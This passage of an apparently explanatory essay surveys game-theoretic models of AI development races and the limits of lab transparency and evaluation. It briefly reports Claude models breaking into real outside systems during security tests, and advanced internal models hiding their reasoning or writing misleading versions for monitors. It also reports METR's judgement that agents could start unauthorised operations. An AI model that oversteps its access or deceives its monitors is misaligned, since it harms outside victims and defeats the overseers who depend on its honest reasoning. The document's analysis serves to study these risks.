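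The police, like the pedestrians in the Volkswagen example, could not have protected themselves by choosing a more careful company. The mistake looks like a gap in the instructions, and no public evidence suggests that competition caused it. But the lab has to do the work of closing such gaps, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

### Harm that is hard to trace

Anthropic did suffer some consequences from the incident. The police publicly criticised it, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. But it faced these consequences only because it looked for the problem and reported it. It found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the event, and on 7 October it told the police, who until then had not known that the tip existed. A lab that never searched its logs would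 have had nothing to disclose and received no criticism.

In the private race, suppose the maximum risk is 10 percent, a setback does 600 of harm to outsiders, and lawsuits or lost customers make the player who caused it bear all of that harm. Unsafe play then adds an expected loss of 60, which is more than the 50.4 it gains against a Safe rival or the 55.8 against an Unsafe one, so the player chooses Safe. If outsiders can trace only half of all setbacks to their source, the expected loss falls to 30 and the player chooses Unsafe again. Setbacks then become more frequent, and each still does as much harm to outsiders as before.

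Tracing harm to its source can be hard even for the developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, among transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An outside victim doesn't have these records to search and may not know that an AI was involved.

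Labs have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread over many people, even when its source is known. If an AI model wastes ten minutes of each of a million people's time, the total is about 19 years, but hardly anyone would complain or change supplier over ten minutes. If several labs' models fill police tip lines with plausible nonsense, detectives may start to ignore all online tips, and no single submission will have caused it. Each lab could then correctly say that the tip lines would be in much the same state without its model's submissions.

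## When shared danger leads rivals to slow down

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a speed at the start and keeps to it, and Tan's players assume that the other side will accelerate whatever they do. Real labs can change speed at any time and can see at least some of what their rivals build. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms with both abilities and ask when they would slow to a safe speed without a government making them. The heads of several American labs publicly supported such pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up with, in September 2026.

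### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm's AI has a capability level that rises at a speed the firm chooses, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The firms see each other's levels and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The danger depends only on the more capable of the two AIs. While that AI is at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Above the threshold, there is a risk of disaster, which may grow as the AI gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

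Before a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

e^(*a* × own capability − *b* × rival's capability).

*a* measures how much a firm's profit rises with its own capability, and *b* measures how much it falls with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *a* is larger than *b*, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profit at a rate *r*, and development costs them nothing.

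One illustration uses *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, which are not estimates for real labs. Suppose both firms start level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. At a discount rate of 3, that income is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4 times the starting profit rate. If both race, profit grows at a rate of 1, but the hazard reduces expected future profit just as extra discounting would. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345 times the starting profit rate.

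The hazard usually grows as racing firms move past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. Two cutoffs then divide the possible outcomes into three regions.

| Effective hazard | With *g* = 0.5 | With *g* = 0.9 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
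| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 | Pacing |

In these equilibria, each firm's strategy depends only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, and is a best response from every such position. The table compares only racing and pacing, so there may be other equilibria.

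### What each cutoff measures

Slowing from full speed to *g* costs a firm (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth, because its own capability rises more slowly. If the rival also slows, the firm regains (1 − *g*)*b*. The net cost of a joint slowdown is therefore (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), which is the lower cutoff. In return, the firm avoids the hazard. When the effective hazard is below the cutoff, both firms earn more by racing.

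A joint slowdown cannot last in that region because either firm can start racing and be sure of earning at least as much as if both raced. A firm that races from an equal start is always at least as capable as its rival, so it sets the frontier. The danger is then the same as if both raced, and the firm's profit is at least as high.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will not slow down. Suppose the leader is exactly on the threshold and a racing rival is some way behind. By slowing to *g*, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*a*, and the rival does not slow in return. But the leader avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, because an AI below the threshold adds no danger. If the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*a*, even a brief slowdown leaves the leader better off, so racing at all times is no longer a best response.

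This argument works only for a firm with a lead. If two firms are level and one slows down alone, the other advances the frontier at the same speed as before, so the slower firm loses ground without becoming any safer. Above the upper cutoff, racing is not an equilibrium because a leader would earn more by slowing down.

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader on the threshold keeps to speed *g* while its rival races to catch up, and then both pace. The leader gives up its lead so that its rival has as much to lose as it does from a renewed race. A leader above the threshold may pause completely. But if safety is too far behind, it keeps racing, because a pause does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

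### Why the middle region depends on trust

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing to racing, but racing is still the best response to a rival that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is on the threshold at 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and the leader's payoff depends on what the rival does next.

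| Leader's choice | Rival after catching up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | Never catches up | 0.345 |
| Pace until level | Paces too | 0.370 |
| Pace until level | Races on, so both race | 0.340 |

Pacing is worth the risk if the leader is at least 17 percent confident that its rival will join in. In the private race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, an always-Safe player needed 68 percent confidence, partly because it had committed to Safe for the whole race. A pacing leader loses little if its rival refuses to slow down, because it can start racing again immediately.

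Firms can also sustain a joint slowdown through a threat called a grim trigger, in which each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away. In the private race, a player that opened with Unsafe gained half a step before its rival could copy it, which could be enough to win the whole prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the rival responds immediately, so a firm that breaks away gains no lead and gives up a joint slowdown worth 0.4 for a race worth 0.345. The threat is credible because once one firm is racing, the other does best to race as well.

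Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms earn at least as much from pacing as from racing. The result requires each firm to see the other's progress, since a firm that could advance in secret would build a lead before its rival reacted.

The threat is harsh if someone carries it out by mistake, because two firms that race forever are certain to face a disaster eventually. The firms may also have little time to turn back. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms that have raced for only about 0.12 units of time earn more by racing on than by waiting for safety to catch up.

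An earlier model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows how much trust matters when restarting is impossible. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. In one example, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit rate, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 times that rate. But each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops.

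Suppose a firm takes two units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If it thinks there is less than a 9 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium is a race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever shrinks as their trust grows. The percentages in this example are low because stopping together has a much higher payoff than racing.

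Cooperation between firms can endanger everyone else. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, sufficiently patient firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each firm accepts the danger from its rival's turn because it will get a turn of its own. This arrangement exposes the public to a hazard that pacing would have avoided.

### Why low danger is the hard case

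If the constant hazard above the threshold is 0.3 instead of 0.9, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.3), or 0.435, compared with 0.4 for pacing. Both firms prefer the race, so the game is a Deadlock. Trust does not help, since each firm would race even if it were sure the other would pace, and neither would see a race as a punishment.

A hazard of 0.3 is low only compared with the profits from growth. It means a 26 percent chance of disaster within one unit of time, and disaster becomes nearly certain if the race lasts long enough. The firms accept this because they discount the future heavily and their profits grow faster in the meantime.

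As a result, making AI somewhat less dangerous can make a disaster more likely. Suppose two firms are pacing, which keeps the danger at zero, and the hazard above the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The lower hazard raises the expected payoff from racing, so the firms will move into the region where the hazard is 0.4. Tan's model predicts that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect whether players race, but here a greater danger can stop the race because a firm's own choices affect whether the disaster happens.

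Faster safety progress helps more because it reduces what firms give up by pacing. Suppose the hazard is 4.8 times the distance above the threshold. With *g* = 0.5, the effective hazard is about 0.73, in the middle region. With *g* = 0.9, the distance grows more slowly when firms race, and the effective hazard falls to 0.202. But the upper cutoff falls from 1.0 to 0.2, just below the effective hazard, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show that patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

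If the hazard rises slowly enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the maximum speed of development.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

A one-shot game can use the same payoffs. Two level firms on the threshold each choose once between pacing forever and racing forever, and neither can respond to the other. With *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard above the threshold, a firm's payoffs are as follows.

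| Hazard | Both pace | It races alone | Both race | It paces alone | One-shot game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Stag hunt |

The one-shot game changes type at 0.5 and 1.0, the same cutoffs as before. Between them it is a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm gains by racing while its rival is stuck at the slower speed. If the rival can respond at once, that gain disappears and pacing becomes an equilibrium. Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on both how dangerous it is and how fast rivals can respond.

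Abraham and colleagues find a similar dividing line for two countries racing to AGI. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and both countries lose *c* if either accelerates. If *x* is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average, before subtracting *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain exceeds *c*, and a coordination game when *c* is larger. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 30 percent, the dividing line is a loss of 16.

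They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. The threat to accelerate forever can then keep both countries restrained, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If AGI may arrive in the next round, the threat no longer works, because the game could end before the other country can carry it out.

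*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers a common argument for racing, which it quotes from the writer Hunter Ash. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if an enemy fires first. Ash argues that with AGI, building the weapon and firing it are the same act, so a country that has held back cannot retaliate. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

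The essay's reply uses the limit described earlier. That limit is 50 percent only if doom is as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad. Above the limit, a treaty needs verification more than punishment.

Fudenberg and Koh's regions support the essay's main claim that enough danger turns a one-shot race into a stag hunt. But the essay's title overstates this, since its model is still a prisoner's dilemma below the limit. The essay gives no reason to expect restraint there, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is possible in their middle region if rivals respond quickly.

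The essay's view of what the players want is too optimistic when danger is very low. It assumes that the loser loses exactly as much as the winner gains, so two racing sides can never both expect to gain. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that without this assumption the race can become a Deadlock. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for winning, -4 for losing and -90 for doom. If both sides race, each expects a positive payoff when the probability of doom is below 3.2 percent. In that range both prefer the race, and between 3.2 and 10 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

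Ash's argument still partly holds in the middle region. If one side could finish a decisive AI in secret, its rival would respond too late, and the one-shot payoffs would apply. The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks arms control would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. At a hazard of 0.9, both would be right that a firm gains by breaking out. At 1.2, the firm would lose even if its rival never responded, getting 0.370 instead of 0.4.

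*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states racing to build superintelligence are in a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will too, so even far from perfect verification could be enough.

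That low figure follows from the assumption that racing alone is worth 2. If it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman defend their payoffs by arguing that an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for could provoke a war, escape control or destroy democracy in the country that built it. They also show how easily distrust can outweigh the danger. If the US thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and that China has a 20 percent chance of building the AI if the US holds back, it will build, as long as it considers the two outcomes equally bad.

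Researchers still disagree about which game to start from. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the US and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both sides sabotage each other. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. Neither view holds at every level of danger, and nobody has measured the hazard or the profit effects that would show which case applies to real labs.

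### Where the assumptions matter

The two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* agree about the hazard. Suppose instead that one believes it is 0.9 and the other 0.3. The less worried firm expects a payoff of 0.435 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races even if its rival threatens to race in return. The more worried firm then does best to race too. One confident firm can therefore start a race that a more cautious rival would have preferred to avoid.

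With more than two firms, at least one is more likely to be this confident. The two-firm results also don't show how several leaders would divide a slowdown, or whether every follower would stop racing after catching up.

The labs in the model also cannot change how quickly safety improves. In reality, pacing might free chips and researchers for safety work. If that raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.9, pacing would be worth 0.476 instead of 0.4. Pacing could also slow safety research, if researchers need the newest AI systems to find out how they fail. The model would then overstate the benefit of pacing.

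In this model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. The omission matters most in the low-danger region, where the firms are content to race. At a hazard of 0.3, the two firms together gain 0.07 by racing instead of pacing. If we discount outsiders' losses at the same rate as profits, racing does more harm than good once a disaster would cost outsiders more than about 0.77. That is less than the 0.87 the two firms together expect to earn from the race, though the comparison leaves out any gain to customers from having better AI sooner.

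## What labs do not know about each other's capabilities, or their own

Players in the private race see the exact score after every round and know the maximum risk from the start. A real lab has to guess how capable its rival's AI is, how capable its own is, how hard the goal is to reach, and how dangerous an AI of a given capability would be.

Uncertainty about the danger is the easiest kind to add to the private race. Suppose the maximum risk is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, and a player faces an always-Safe rival for nine rounds. Always playing Unsafe earns 109.4 at the lower risk and 12.2 at the higher, an average of 60.8, which is just above the 59 from always playing Safe. The player therefore plays Unsafe, as it would if it knew the risk was 50 percent. Only the average risk matters here, because expected earnings fall in a straight line as the risk rises.

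If a test could reveal the risk beforehand, the player would choose Unsafe if the risk were 10 percent and Safe if it were 90 percent, and would earn 84.2 on average. The test would therefore be worth up to 23.4 to the player. It would be worth less to a lab if outsiders bore most of the loss, because the result would then matter less to the lab's own earnings.

### A single choice of safety

The other unknowns need a different model. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*, each lab has a capability *x* that falls at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

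*x* − *s*,

and the lab with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a lab gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 a lab does not mind who wins.

The range μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A lab that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 1, this lets the weakest possible lab match the strongest one taking every precaution. If μ is 2, it makes up only half the difference.

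How careful two labs are depends on what they know when they choose.

When neither lab knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. A lab that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, because the lab gets *s* instead of *s*(1 − *e*). But the lab also loses ε in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/2, which gives *s* = μ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

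**Each lab knows only its own capability.** A strong lab is likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose from a disaster and less need to cut corners. The same balancing gives *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1. The more capable lab always wins, but its capability may still be low.

**Each lab knows both capabilities.** Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at *s*. To overtake it, the other lab has to set its own safety more than Δ lower, so its AI would work with a probability of slightly less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. When two labs know they are level, the winner takes no precautions.

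The table shows the resulting probability of disaster.

| Enmity *e* | Range μ | Labs know nothing | Labs know their own capability | Labs know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The first row is easy to check. Labs that know nothing choose a safety of 1/2. Labs that know only their own capability choose a safety of half that capability. The better of two random labs has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3. If labs know both capabilities, the leader's safety equals the gap between them, which also averages 1/3.

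In every row, the race is safest when labs know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A lab that does not know whether it is weak has no particular reason to be desperate. Once labs learn their positions, the weak or closely matched ones cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm caused by people knowing something true.

It is less clear whether labs should also know their rivals' capabilities. When each lab knows only its own capability, the danger is that both labs are weak, so that the winner is weak too. When they know both capabilities, the danger is that the labs are closely matched. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that both labs are weak falls as 1/μ², but the chance of a close match falls only as 1/μ. At *e* = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information. In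 the third row of the table, however, public information is safer because a leader that can see its lead often doesn't need to take shortcuts.

The same reasoning gives formulas for *n* labs, with *k* standing for *en* − *e* + 1.

| Labs know | Risk of disaster below the limit | Limit for μ | Risk above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(*en*) | *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)*k*) | *k* | *k*^*n*/((*n* + 1)μ^*n*) |
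| All capabilities | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | *e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*) |

Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that an organisation could be unsure of its own capability because it knew what staff and money it had, but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Labs now have working models and test scores, so the model's other two cases describe them better. In one, each lab knows only its own capability, and in the other, each lab knows every lab's. The model gives no general answer about which of these two is more dangerous.

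### When the better lab can lose

The higher score always wins in the Oxford model, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the model but add luck. They write about two states developing a military technology. If their scores are *k*1 and *k*2, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*1) / (e^(*mk*1) + e^(*mk*2)).

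The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lab with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 88 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

Luck makes a race much less dangerous when the rivals know they are closely matched. When two rivals are level, giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by *m*/4 times the amount given up. Each rival balances this gain against the added risk and chooses a safety of 2/(*em*), capped at 1. At *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is zero if *m* is 2, 50 percent if *m* is 4 and 90 percent if *m* is 20, compared with 100 percent without luck.

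Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore revise the claim that information is dangerous. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a range of 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at *m* = 6. The difference shrinks again as races approach the extreme where the higher score always wins. There, the 2013 formulas give a chance of disaster of about 49.5 percent in both cases for these values.

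Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented the build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, intensified a close race by revealing that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite programme he had been content to let run late.

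These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, and each case has other possible explanations. Building many missiles also doesn't imply building them carelessly.

For AI labs, whether openness helps depends on how much a small lead matters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other within weeks, which suggests that a lead in one release decides little. If so, openness should help. But if a lab could use a slightly better model to build the next one much faster, a small lead might become permanent. Decisiveness would then be high, and two labs that knew they were level would have the strongest reasons to cut corners. Labs' beliefs about decisiveness matter as much as the truth, since a lab that wrongly expects a small lead to be permanent will still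 race for it.

### Learning by waiting

A lab that does not know how to use a technology safely can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose in every period whether to deploy a technology or wait. Each state's knowledge rises through three levels at random times, and both states can see each other's level. With more knowledge, a state can deploy a more powerful version of the technology, or deploy the same version more safely. At the third level, it can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

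A simplified round shows why a state that is behind may refuse to wait. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 29 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise its rival wins. Count the harm from a disaster as 1 and the harm from a rival's win as *e*. The expected harm is then *e* if the state waits and 0.11 + 0.6*e* if it deploys, so it deploys if *e* is above 0.275. If it caught up first, it might be able to deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1 percent risk of disaster.

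When enmity is high and even the weaker technology has a good chance of winning, the race becomes safer if the trailing state catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the trailing state in this case to a runner who is far enough behind to need a shortcut but close enough to win with one. When enmity is moderate or the weaker technology is poor, the trailing state holds back until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous. In the Oxford model, by contrast, labs have no safer version to wait for, so a race they know is close is always the worst case.

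Learning can also increase the danger. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage if the risk of doing so is less than about 17 percent. If the risk is above 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever deploys it. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Once both states were already using the most powerful version, they could not become any less cautious, so further research would eventually reduce the danger.

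Both results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, as in the private race. The states no longer need to hurry to avoid a disaster caused by a reckless rival, but they still want to win.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In one version of their model, a firm's rival learns of a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for that long before its rival finds out, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed at which safety advances. The rival can race in response, but it never closes the gap.

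In the earlier illustration, with *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 times the starting profit rate. Racing in secret is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4*L*).

If the rival finds out at once, this comes to 0.345 and the firm does better by not cheating. The value of cheating rises with the lag and reaches 0.4 when *L* is about 0.61. Beyond this critical lag, the threat to race in return no longer keeps the firms pacing.

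| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

The critical lag exists only at these intermediate hazards. Below a hazard of 0.5, pacing fails at any lag, and at 1.0 or above it can last at any lag, because a firm would lose by racing even if its rival never responded. The time units in this illustration do not correspond to calendar time, so the table does not show how many weeks of secrecy real labs could tolerate.

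The two lessons differ because the labs use information for different purposes. In the Oxford model, each lab chooses its safety level once and nobody can respond afterwards. A lab that knows its rival's capability can't use that knowledge to deter the rival, only to judge how much it would gain by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms already know that they start level. Each needs to find out whether the other has pulled ahead, because it can't punish a move it doesn't see.

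A lab could reveal whether it is keeping to a certain pace without revealing exactly how capable its AI is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from an evaluator inside the lab who tracks its unreleased models. To discourage cheating, the evaluator would need to report a breach quickly but might not need to publish a ranking.

The version with a lag makes hidden models look too harmless by assuming that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. Unreleased models have caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

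### The gap between internal and released models

A lab's own staff can use a new model for weeks or months before anyone else can. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A rival that judged Anthropic by its public models during those weeks would have underestimated its capabilities.

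The gap between unreleased and public models appears to be large at the end of 2026. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who described the unreleased models as far more powerful. Some staff want to keep future models internal permanently, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and employees who want a slowdown may be more willing to talk. But there is also public evidence. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Rivals can infer from such results that a stronger model exists, but not how strong it is at everything else.

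Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen. Preparing a model for the public takes safeguards, legal work and extra training, which distract a lab from building the next model. The lab may also earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model. And as progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months means a larger difference in capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, if racing became twice as fast while safety advanced at the same speed, the hidden lead would triple, from 0.5*L* to 1.5*L*.

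Patel proposes barring a lab from using a model to build its successor until the public has had the model for at least 90 days. This would limit a lab's secret lead to roughly one generation of models. But Patel's forecast is based on the labs' incentives, not on measurements of the gap over time.

Progress does seem to have sped up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

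Even with full access to its own records, Anthropic was unsure whether AI had doubled the speed of its research. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

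Outsiders can check even less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Neither the Oxford model nor Fudenberg and Koh's includes this reason for secrecy. In both, a lab can learn how capable its rival is without becoming more capable itself, but detailed evidence about a real lab's progress may also show others how to copy it.

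An earlier exercise, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but could not make those operations very hard to shut down. Companies could remove non-public information from the report or withdraw without an announcement, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them.

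This arrangement avoids telling labs who is ahead, since the Oxford model suggests that doing so can be dangerous. But it covers only a single month and lets labs leave silently, so it is no use for detecting a lab that has broken an agreement to slow down. Repeated checks would work better for that. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues, for other reasons, that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than checks on one model at its release.

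### How much the tests can tell

Even an evaluator with full access needs tests that can distinguish between models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's test tasks, few of which were very long.

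The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original results. At that pace, the interval covers more than 14 months of progress. Comparisons between two models are more precise, since both attempt the same tasks. But a capability limit set in hours would be very hard to enforce with such a test, and a lab close to the limit could honestly believe it was below it.

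METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring these capabilities is getting harder. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. METR's staff found none of the tests that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

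The race models treat capability as a single number, so one lab is always ahead or the two are level. If one real lab leads in coding and another in research judgment, both may believe they are ahead, or both may believe they are behind. In the Oxford model, the danger arises when both believe they are behind, because a lab that thinks it is weak takes fewer precautions.

Safety may be harder to measure than capability, because a model can behave differently when someone is checking. Researchers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. The people who spoke to Mills said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

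Armstrong and colleagues assume that each lab gets exactly the safety level it chooses. In the first row of their results, two labs that know nothing about capability each choose a safety of 0.5. If the labs' tests overstate safety by 0.2, the true level is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70 percent instead of 50. Neither lab would have a reason to take more care, because both would still believe the risk was 50 percent.

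## Who the players are: the number of labs and the interests inside them

Most of the models so far have two or three players, and each player is a whole company with one set of payoffs. Adding a company changes what the others gain from speed. Founders, directors, investors and staff within a company may also want different things.

### More firms sharing the same resources

In the private race, extra players made Unsafe play more tempting. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm whoever causes it. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift them towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely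 to bring doom.

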